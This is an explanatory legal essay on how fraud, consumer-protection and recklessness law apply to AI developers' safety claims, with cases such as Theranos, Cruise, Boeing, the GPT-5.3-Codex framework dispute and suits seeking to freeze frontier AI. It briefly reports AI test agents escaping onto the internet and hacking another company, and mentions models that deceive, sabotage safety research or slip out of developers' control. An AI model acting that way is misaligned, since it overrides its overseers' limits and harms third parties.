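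Puffery is sales talk that is too vague or boastful for a sensible buyer to rely on. In *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons* (1918), a seller had praised its vacuum cleaners extravagantly and said that it had never tried to market them. Judge Learned Hand treated the praise as talk that buyers discount, especially when they can examine the machines, but he sent the claim about marketing to a jury. By the same reasoning, "the world's most trustworthy AI" is probably puffery, while "refuses 99% of requests for weapons instructions" is a factual claim that somebody can check. The word "safe" is harder to classify because its meaning depends on context. It is vague in a slogan, but much more specific when a seller uses it to answer a hospital's question about missed tumours.

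A promise counts as a false statement only if the speaker does not intend to keep it when making it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. To base a common-law fraud claim on that pledge, a plaintiff would need evidence that OpenAI never meant to honour it, such as a budget drawn up the same week. Evidence that the company changed its mind a year later would not be enough.

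### Silence and half-truths

Silence is not usually fraud, because a developer that publishes nothing about safety has made no false statement. The common law makes exceptions when the developer owes the listener a duty of trust, actively hides something, or learns that an earlier statement has become untrue while the listener still relies on it. For example, if a developer tells a hospital in March that its tests found no problems, and tests in June show that the system misses tumours, the developer must correct its statement before the hospital signs in July.

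A half-truth is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. "The model passed 38 of our 40 safety tests" may be accurate, but it misleads a hospital if both failures involved cancer. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure silence in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure, whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, had not told investors about an international rule that would sharply reduce demand for the fuel. The justices held unanimously that a half-truth can support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud, but that pure silence cannot. They compared pure silence to a child saying nothing about eating a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child admitting only to having had dessert.

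### Materiality and scienter

A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important to the decision. The tumour rate is clearly material to the hospital. An inflated score on a mathematics test probably isn't, though it might be to an investor comparing the developer with its competitors.

The classic case on scienter is the English decision *Derry v. Peek* (1889). The directors of a Plymouth tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. But the company needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took for granted. The Board refused for most of the route, the company failed, and a shareholder sued. The House of Lords ruled for the directors because they had honestly believed what they said. Fraud requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true.

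An AI company that announces a regulator's approval early because approval looks certain would have the same defence, as would an executive who misread a test report and sincerely thought the model had passed. An executive who signed a statement that the model had passed without asking whether anyone had run the tests would not have this defence, because she did not care whether the statement was true. A foolish belief can be honest, but the more foolish it is, the less likely a jury is to believe that the defendant held it.

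A careless false statement may support a claim of negligent misrepresentation rather than fraud. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, which had allegedly endorsed the shoes without examining them properly. An outside evaluator that carelessly certifies a medical AI model could face a similar claim.

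### Reliance and loss

The developer must have intended, or at least expected, people like the plaintiff to rely on the statement. That is easy to show for a sales page aimed at hospitals and harder for a technical paper written for other engineers.

The hospital must then prove that it relied on the sentence and was justified in doing so. It usually has no duty to investigate, but it can't ignore obvious warnings. If its doctors ran a trial before the purchase and saw the model miss tumours, the developer will say that the hospital relied on its doctors instead. If a patient whose tumour the model missed never saw the sentence, she can sue for negligence, but an ordinary fraud claim will probably fail, just as the misrepresentation claim against Tesla failed because neither crash victim had relied on anything the company said.

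States differ in how they measure the loss. Suppose the hospital paid $1 million for a model that is worth $600,000 but would have been worth $1.2 million if the sentence had been true. Some states would award $400,000, the difference between the price and the real value. Others would award $600,000, the difference between the real value and the value as described.

Investors in public companies can prove reliance more easily. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts can presume that the market price of a widely traded share reflects a company's public statements, so an investor who relied on the price need not have read them. They must still prove that the lie caused their loss, typically by showing that the price fell when the truth came out. Investors in private companies generally do not get the presumption and must prove what they were told.

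### How the required state of mind varies

A private investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter. Appeals courts accept recklessness as scienter, but only if the speaker's conduct was an extreme departure from ordinary care and the speaker knew, or could hardly have missed, that it might mislead investors. The investor must also plead facts that make a guilty explanation at least as convincing as an innocent one. The judge decides this before discovery, when the investor may not have seen any of the company's internal test reports.

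The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets, has an easier alternative. Under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, it needs to prove only negligence when someone obtains money by making an untrue statement in a sale of securities. In August 2026, the SEC used this provision against GenesisAI, an AI start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers that did not exist. The complaint alleged only that the company and its founder should have known the projections had no reasonable basis. The founder settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay back $50,000 with interest and to pay a $50,000 penalty.

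Wire fraud is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property through materially false statements, some use of electronic communications, and an intent to defraud. An honest belief in the statement is a defence. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors need not prove that anyone relied on the statement or suffered damages. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had won work repairing Philadelphia's transport structures by lying about using a disadvantaged supplier. It held that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant to cause the state a financial loss. A developer that wins a contract by inventing a safety audit could therefore commit wire fraud even if its model works perfectly.

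The property requirement limits the reach of wire fraud. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued gambling licence was not property in the state's hands, so lying to obtain one did not defraud the state under the mail fraud statute. The wire fraud statute has nearly the same wording. Prosecutors who think a company lied to a safety regulator therefore often have to charge a different offence.

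| Rule | State of mind | Must someone have relied on the statement? | Must someone have lost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | Knowledge that it was false, or indifference to its truth | Yes | Yes, or suffered other harm |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness about its truth | Yes | Yes, or suffered other harm |
| Rule 10b-5, private investor | Intent or severe recklessness | Yes, but courts sometimes presume it | Yes |
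| Rule 10b-5, SEC | Intent or severe recklessness | No | No |
| Section 17(a)(2), SEC | Negligence | No | No, but the defendant must have obtained money or property |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | No | No, but the scheme must aim at money or property |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Intent to obstruct a government function by dishonest means | No | No |
| Falsifying a record for a federal investigation | Knowledge, and intent to obstruct or influence it | No | No |
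| Consumer-protection law, government suit | Often none | Usually not | Usually not |

English criminal law also requires neither reliance nor loss. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person is guilty of fraud if he dishonestly makes a statement that he knows is or might be untrue or misleading, intending to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. Since September 2025, a large organization can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that an employee commits for its benefit. The organization has a defence to that offence if it had reasonable prevention procedures, but they are no defence when it is liable for a senior manager's crime under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act.

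### Exaggerating what the AI can do

Most of the AI fraud cases so far concern "AI washing", which means lying about using AI or exaggerating what it can do. The SEC first brought such charges in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, recounts that Delphia claimed its AI could spot companies and trends on the verge of success, while Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither had the capabilities it advertised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. In a later case over Rimar, an AI trading business, one defendant agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty and return $213,611, including interest, according to the law firm BCLP.

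Prosecutors bring charges when the alleged lie is more deliberate. Kubient, an advertising-technology company, told investors that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and caught far more fraudulent advertising traffic than competing products. Quinn Emanuel report that, according to the SEC, the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison.

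Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, is contesting similar charges. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* describes the April 2025 indictment. The app was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap, and Saniger allegedly told investors that AI did this "without human intervention" except in "edge cases". Prosecutors say the automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million this way. According to The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on directors' liability, the SEC also alleges that he sold about $3 million of his own shares, and investors lost tens of millions when the company closed.

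Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. The strongest allegations concern scienter. According to the indictment, he told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, which would suggest he knew the rate was unflattering. He might argue that he disclosed the use of humans in edge cases, but that disclosure would not help him if humans handled nearly every order. Quinn Emanuel describe the case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so it could produce the first contested ruling on how far a founder may exaggerate.

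None of these cases depended on a claim that a model was safe. Capability claims are easier to disprove than safety claims, because an investigator can count the orders that humans placed. A claim to have found "no serious risk" can be true during laboratory testing and look false only after millions of people have used the model.

### Theranos: investors and patients

The prosecution of Theranos, a blood-testing company, covered lies about both capability and safety. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, said the company could run accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the company's Edison device repeatedly failed quality checks and ran only 12 types of test. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Prosecutors charged both Holmes and Balwani with wire fraud and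 conspiracy against investors and, separately, against patients.

A jury convicted Holmes on four counts involving investors and acquitted her on all those involving patients that it considered. It could not agree on the counts involving three people who had invested in 2013. A second jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those involving patients.

The investors could describe what Holmes and Balwani had told them and why it mattered. One testified that Holmes and Balwani had claimed $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense, although the company had no revenue in 2012 and 2013. Holmes admitted putting drug companies' logos on favourable reports that those companies had not approved. Some investors watched demonstrations in which the device only appeared to test their blood, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other machines. Several said that knowing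 the truth about the machines would have affected their decisions. Wire fraud does not require reliance, but this testimony helped prove that the lies were material and that Holmes wanted the investors' money.

The patients had seen advertisements and other marketing. One woman's test wrongly showed that she had HIV, and another's gave incorrect results about her pregnancy. A wrong result proves that a test was unreliable, but not that Holmes was trying to cheat that patient. Balwani oversaw the laboratory, and the evidence linked him to both the inaccurate results and the purchase of advertisements. This may explain why the juries reached different verdicts, although jurors don't have to give reasons and the evidence differed between the two trials.

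The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million, and affirmed them again that December in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). A judge later took a year off Holmes's sentence of eleven and a quarter years under a rule for first-time offenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term* (2026). Like the patients, an AI company's users face the physical danger but have usually read only marketing, while investors have slides, emails and notes of meetings with the chief executive.

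### Deceiving a regulator

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency. According to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees described the crash on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. The written report also left out the dragging. Cruise sent the agency the full video that day but did not correct the omission, even in a later report ten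 days after the crash.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported that the agency had separately fined it $1.5 million. The agency had specifically asked for a written account of what happened after the impact, and Cruise's was a half-truth. The full video would be a good defence to an accusation that Cruise had hidden everything, but not to this charge. Prosecutors didn't have to decide whether Cruise or the first driver was more to blame for the woman's injuries.

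Boeing's much larger case concerned MCAS, software on the 737 Max that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing had changed MCAS to let it operate at much lower speeds than originally planned, which made it more relevant to ordinary flights. According to the charge that the Department of Justice filed in January 2021, a Boeing employee emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2017 asking it to "Delete MCAS" from a report on the plane because the software worked "way outside the normal operating envelope". Neither the final report nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes both 737 Max crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes.

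Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers agreements to obstruct a government agency by deceit, even if nobody takes money or property from the agency. They did not have to prove that an honest email would have saved anyone, as they would for manslaughter, and the crashes' location in Indonesia and Ethiopia was not an obstacle. They also charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with wire fraud, a property offence, against airlines that bought the plane. A jury acquitted him in 2022. He had argued that he was a scapegoat for a failure of the company's culture.

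Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement worth more than $2.5 billion. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski) breaks this down into a $243.6 million fine, $500 million for a fund for crash victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines. About 70% of the money went to the airlines and only 20% to the families' fund.

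The prosecution ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Department of Justice found Boeing in breach of the agreement because the company had not run an adequate programme to prevent fraud (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December, and in May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that the new agreement required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures.

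Judge Reed O'Connor of the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case in November 2025, though he plainly disliked the deal. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. He concluded that the law did not let him overrule prosecutors who had acted in good faith. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May.

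A developer that hid a dangerous capability from a federal agency testing its model could face the same charge before anyone was hurt. The Boeing case suggests that deceit is easier to prove than homicide, at least when there is evidence of the deceit in company emails. But the victims' families got no trial, and no court decided whether Boeing's conduct amounted to criminal recklessness.

### Consumer-protection law

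Government agencies can stop misleading marketing without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, asks whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. A company that says "We tested this model and found no serious risk" may not be committing common-law fraud if it honestly believes the claim, but the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive if the tests were too weak to support it, even if the model later proves safe.

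The FTC used this approach against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC made the order final in 2025. In 2024 Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised fewer than one severe "hallucination", or invented statement, per 100,000. The state alleged the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

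States are now bringing much broader claims about chatbots under their own laws. Florida's civil suit accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida also pleads fraud and asks the court to make OpenAI comply with the state's deceptive practices law and stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The eight states that sued in October allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. Bernard and Hendrix write that the complaints treat even the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade of safety.

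OpenAI's best defense of its vaguer claims is that they are puffery. The states also attack its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", which sounds like ordinary sales talk. An age rating is more specific, because parents use it to decide whether a child may have the app. The states will still need to show what a reasonable parent would take the rating to mean. It could mean that the company thinks the app is suitable for most 13-year-olds, or that it has tested the app for dangers to them.

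European Union law also forbids commercial practices that mislead consumers, whether or not the company intended to deceive. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for such practices without going to court first.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI developers make their most detailed safety statements in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework consists mostly of promises about what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous in some way. A system card contains statements of fact about the tests on a particular model and opinions about what the results mean.

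In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, making it the first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI gave this interpretation in the model's system card, where it also said that the model had not shown such autonomy.

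The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

The allegation would make a weak common-law fraud claim. A court would first have to decide that OpenAI's interpretation of its promise was wrong, and the company could still say that it had held that interpretation honestly. The system card also disclosed that the finding on autonomy came from substitute tests, so the finding is hard to attack under *Omnicare* unless those tests pointed the other way or OpenAI's experts did not believe it. There is also no obvious victim who relied on the framework and lost money. The timing is less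 favourable to OpenAI, because it published the clarification with the model when it could have amended the framework beforehand. Emails showing that staff had understood the safeguards to be mandatory until the safeguards threatened to delay the release would be far better evidence of bad faith than the disputed wording.

Reliance and loss would matter less if California brought the case, because its SB 53 separately prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework. The state's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026.

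## Suing or prosecuting over risk before harm occurs

A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine, but no one can sue her for negligence, because damages compensate for a loss and she has caused none. For the same reason, an AI company that carelessly releases a dangerous model owes no damages until the model injures someone. Usually this matters little, because the prospect of paying later gives the company a reason to take care now. That incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, because the company can't pay more than it has, however many people die.

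Courts sometimes compensate people for exposure to a danger. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), four people who lived near a landfill in California learned that toxic waste from a tyre factory had got into their wells. None of them had cancer. The California Supreme Court said that such plaintiffs could recover the cost of the medical checks they now needed. To recover for their fear of cancer, they had to show that they would probably develop it, unless the company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. However, the four had already drunk the water, and people who fear a model that nobody has built yet have no comparable exposure.

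### Reckless endangerment

Prosecutors can sometimes act before anyone is injured by charging reckless endangerment. Shouse Law Group's *Reckless Endangerment* reprints Colorado's version of the offence, which covers anyone who recklessly "creates a substantial risk of serious bodily injury to another person". Someone who fires a rifle across a crowded park is guilty even if every shot misses. A developer that saw a model switch off ventilators in tests and then connected it to a hospital's ventilators could plausibly be charged.

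Only a prosecutor can bring a charge of reckless endangerment, which is usually a misdemeanour. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, has no general offence of this kind. In Florida, exposing another person to injury through culpable negligence is only a minor misdemeanour. When nobody has been hurt, prosecutors also lack their best evidence that the danger was real, and must rely on experts to convince jurors of it beyond a reasonable doubt.

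### Public nuisance and injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A plaintiff who wants one over a future danger generally has to show that the harm is imminent and that money could not repair it. Money plainly could not repair mass death, so the argument is about whether the harm is imminent.

Plaintiffs who want to stop a danger to a whole community often allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air or safe roads. Government lawyers can sue over any public nuisance, but a private plaintiff in California must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's.

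Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before the worst happens. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground would subside and release the chemicals, which might also explode. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because the harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but proposed a sliding scale, under which a court could act on a lower probability if the harm would be more severe. That scale would help anyone suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, but the majority didn't adopt it.

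A judge will grant a narrow order more readily than a broad one. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), part of a suit over an alleged stalker, Jane Doe's lawyers asked a San Francisco judge to cut off one ChatGPT user and make OpenAI check that he had no new accounts. Doe identified a particular man and threats she said he had already made, and the order would burden OpenAI very little. The judge kept his account blocked for several weeks.

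### *Hunt v. OpenAI* and standing

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court order would probably remedy. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted better safeguards. He alleged public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Scientific American), he described the order he sought as a pause until OpenAI did what it had already said was necessary, such as giving 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

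OpenAI answered that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also argued that Hunt was asking a court to decide policy questions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that September without reaching the nuisance argument. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and Hunt had mostly listed things that AI "could" or "may" do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture. He had not shown that any of them would affect him personally, and his expertise in AI safety did not make up for that. An order against OpenAI alone would also leave its competitors free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. The judge quoted a California judge who had told the plaintiffs in an earlier suit about AI's dangers that they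 were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The court allowed Hunt to try again. By October he had filed an amended complaint and a new request for a restraining order, and the judge told OpenAI to respond to the request (Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)).

A plaintiff who focused on mass death could avoid some of these problems. A death is personal to each victim even if millions of others die too, and the U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that a widely shared injury can support standing if it is concrete. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it said that a "substantial risk" of injury can be enough. But in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Hawaii and California, refused to revive a suit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that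 the plaintiffs feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing.

### The nonprofits' suit

State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

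The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each developer from building or deploying any system more capable than its best one when the suit was filed. The second would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems. The companies could still sell their existing models.

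Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The UCL fits a case about future harm because it lets a judge stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction and sometimes the return of their money, but not damages.

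A private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property because of the practice. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time helping members cope with an insurer's policy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument for federal standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that an organization cannot give itself standing by spending money. The nonprofits therefore have a stronger argument for standing in San Francisco than Hunt had in Honolulu. The developers can still argue that campaigning about technology is these groups' ordinary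 work, so they diverted nothing.

The nonprofits also have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair. The "unlawful" part of the UCL borrows from other laws. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists five unlawful practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
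- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of

The nonprofits argue that such conduct is a public nuisance, citing past incidents and the danger of future ones, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into another company's systems. Incidents like that make the hacking claim the strongest of the five, because it rests on more than speculation. But they are a better argument for securing tests properly than for freezing the development of all more capable models. Anti-hacking statutes also usually require a person to have acted knowingly, which is again hard to prove when an AI agent acts alone.

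Under the "unfair" part of the UCL, some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others require a close link to the policy of a particular law. A judge using the first test would make a calculation like Learned Hand's for an entire industry, without a jury. California judges can decline such a task. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to use the UCL to decide how health insurers should share financial risk with doctors because this was a complex question of economic policy, and a much smaller one than how fast a country should develop AI.

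The first order would also be hard to enforce. Capability has no single scale, so a new model might be better than its predecessor at biology and worse at programming. A judge would need a test that the company could apply in advance to determine which models it may build.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other developers did not immediately respond. No ruling in the case had become public by early December 2026. Outside commentary has been sceptical. Before the nonprofits filed, Law360 reported lawyers' doubts about pre-disaster suits in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction much harder to make. He objects that the nonprofits treat developers' incomplete understanding of their models as an inability to control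 them. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either, and regulators allow them because people can test and monitor them. The comparison is fair, but aircraft and medicines need a regulator's approval before sale, which AI models in the United States generally do not.

State governments are seeking less drastic orders. In September Florida asked the judge in its civil case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the motion was still pending. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A company can meet Florida's condition by hiring an evaluator, so that order is easier to defend than a freeze. The eight states' condition may amount to a freeze, because nobody has a reliable way to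 show that a model is aligned. Attorneys general can generally seek such orders without showing that they lost money themselves.

### When a small probability is a substantial risk

Recklessness requires a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Suppose one company's conduct creates a one-in-ten chance of killing one person, while another's creates a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million. The second company's disaster is 1,000 times less likely. But the expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number who would die, is 1,000 times higher:

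0.1 × 1 = 0.1 deaths

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths

Whether the second risk is substantial depends on whether the size of the harm counts. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the case of the Colorado ski-lift worker who killed another skier, the lower courts had dismissed the manslaughter charge because a death was not likely. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed, holding that a risk can be substantial even if the harm will probably not happen, and that courts must weigh the harm's likelihood together with its degree. One of its examples was a person who aims a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone's head and pulls the trigger. On this reading, a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths could well be substantial.

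The military courts moved in the opposite direction. For years they had applied a two-part test to service members who had sex without disclosing that they had HIV. The test weighed the risk of harm and its magnitude, the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals explains, so a grave enough harm could make up for a low probability. In *United States v. Gutierrez* (2015), the highest military court abandoned that test. The charge was aggravated assault, which required conduct "likely" to cause death or grievous bodily harm, and the court found that the partners' risk of infection, at most one in 500, was too low. According to the HIV Justice Network, Chief Judge James Baker wrote that the issue was whether exposure was likely to cause the injury, not how bad the injury would be for someone who caught HIV. On this reading, the probability has to meet a minimum of its own, so a one-in-10,000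 chance of disaster would fail the test however many people would die.

A probability floor has an odd result if a third company sells a medical device to a million people, each of whom has a separate one-in-10,000 chance of dying from a fault.

| Conduct | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths | Substantial if magnitude counts? | Substantial if probability must pass a floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
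| A one-in-ten chance of one death | 10% | 0.1 | Probably | Probably |
| A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths | 0.01% | 100 | Probably | No |
| A separate one-in-10,000 chance for each of a million users | Almost 100% | 100 | Yes | Yes |

The faulty device and the possible catastrophe put each person in the same danger and have the same expected number of deaths. They differ only in that the device kills people separately, while the catastrophe would kill them all at once. That difference does not seem to make the company less culpable for risking the catastrophe.

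A better argument for a floor is that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Experts who agree that a catastrophe is unlikely may still disagree about whether its probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million. If the size of the harm counts without limit, the guess about probability hardly matters. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected toll of eight deaths, 80 times that of the one-in-ten chance of killing one person. Without a floor, a prosecutor could accuse almost any ambitious scientist of recklessness, and people could not tell in advance what the law forbids.

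*Hall* is still the better guide to most state statutes, because *Gutierrez* interpreted the word "likely", which the usual definition of recklessness does not contain. The Utah statute in *State of Utah v. Robinson*, like the Model Penal Code, refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, and the nature of a risk surely includes how much harm it threatens. But *Hall* concerned the death of one person, and no court has said how to weigh a million deaths. A sensible court would consider the size of the threatened harm only if the prosecutor first proved a real way for the disaster to happen, rather than offering a bare estimate of one in a billion. Test results showing that a model gives amateurs working instructions for a biological weapon would be one such proof.

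### What could justify the risk

Taking a substantial risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. Surgeons, for example, take substantial risks to save their patients. A developer could argue that a new model will speed up medical research and save 1,000 lives, far more than the 100 expected deaths. But the benefit has to come from taking this particular risk, not from AI in general. The nonprofits' proposed order would leave existing models in use, so only the extra benefit of more capable models counts. If a six-month delay would prevent 50 expected deaths by halving the risk but cause 30 deaths by slowing research, going ahead without the delay would be hard to justify, even though the model would do more good than harm overall. Also, unlike the surgeon's patient, most of the people a catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk.

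Developers also argue that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway. That alone is a poor excuse. Two drivers racing through a town are both reckless, even if each can say that the other would have sped anyway. A better argument is that a careful developer's participation lowers the overall risk. Suppose an executive believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if her company continues and 26% if it stops. By her estimates, continuing reduces the risk. But if the chance without her company were really 24.5%, because its exit would slow the other developers down, continuing would add a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe.

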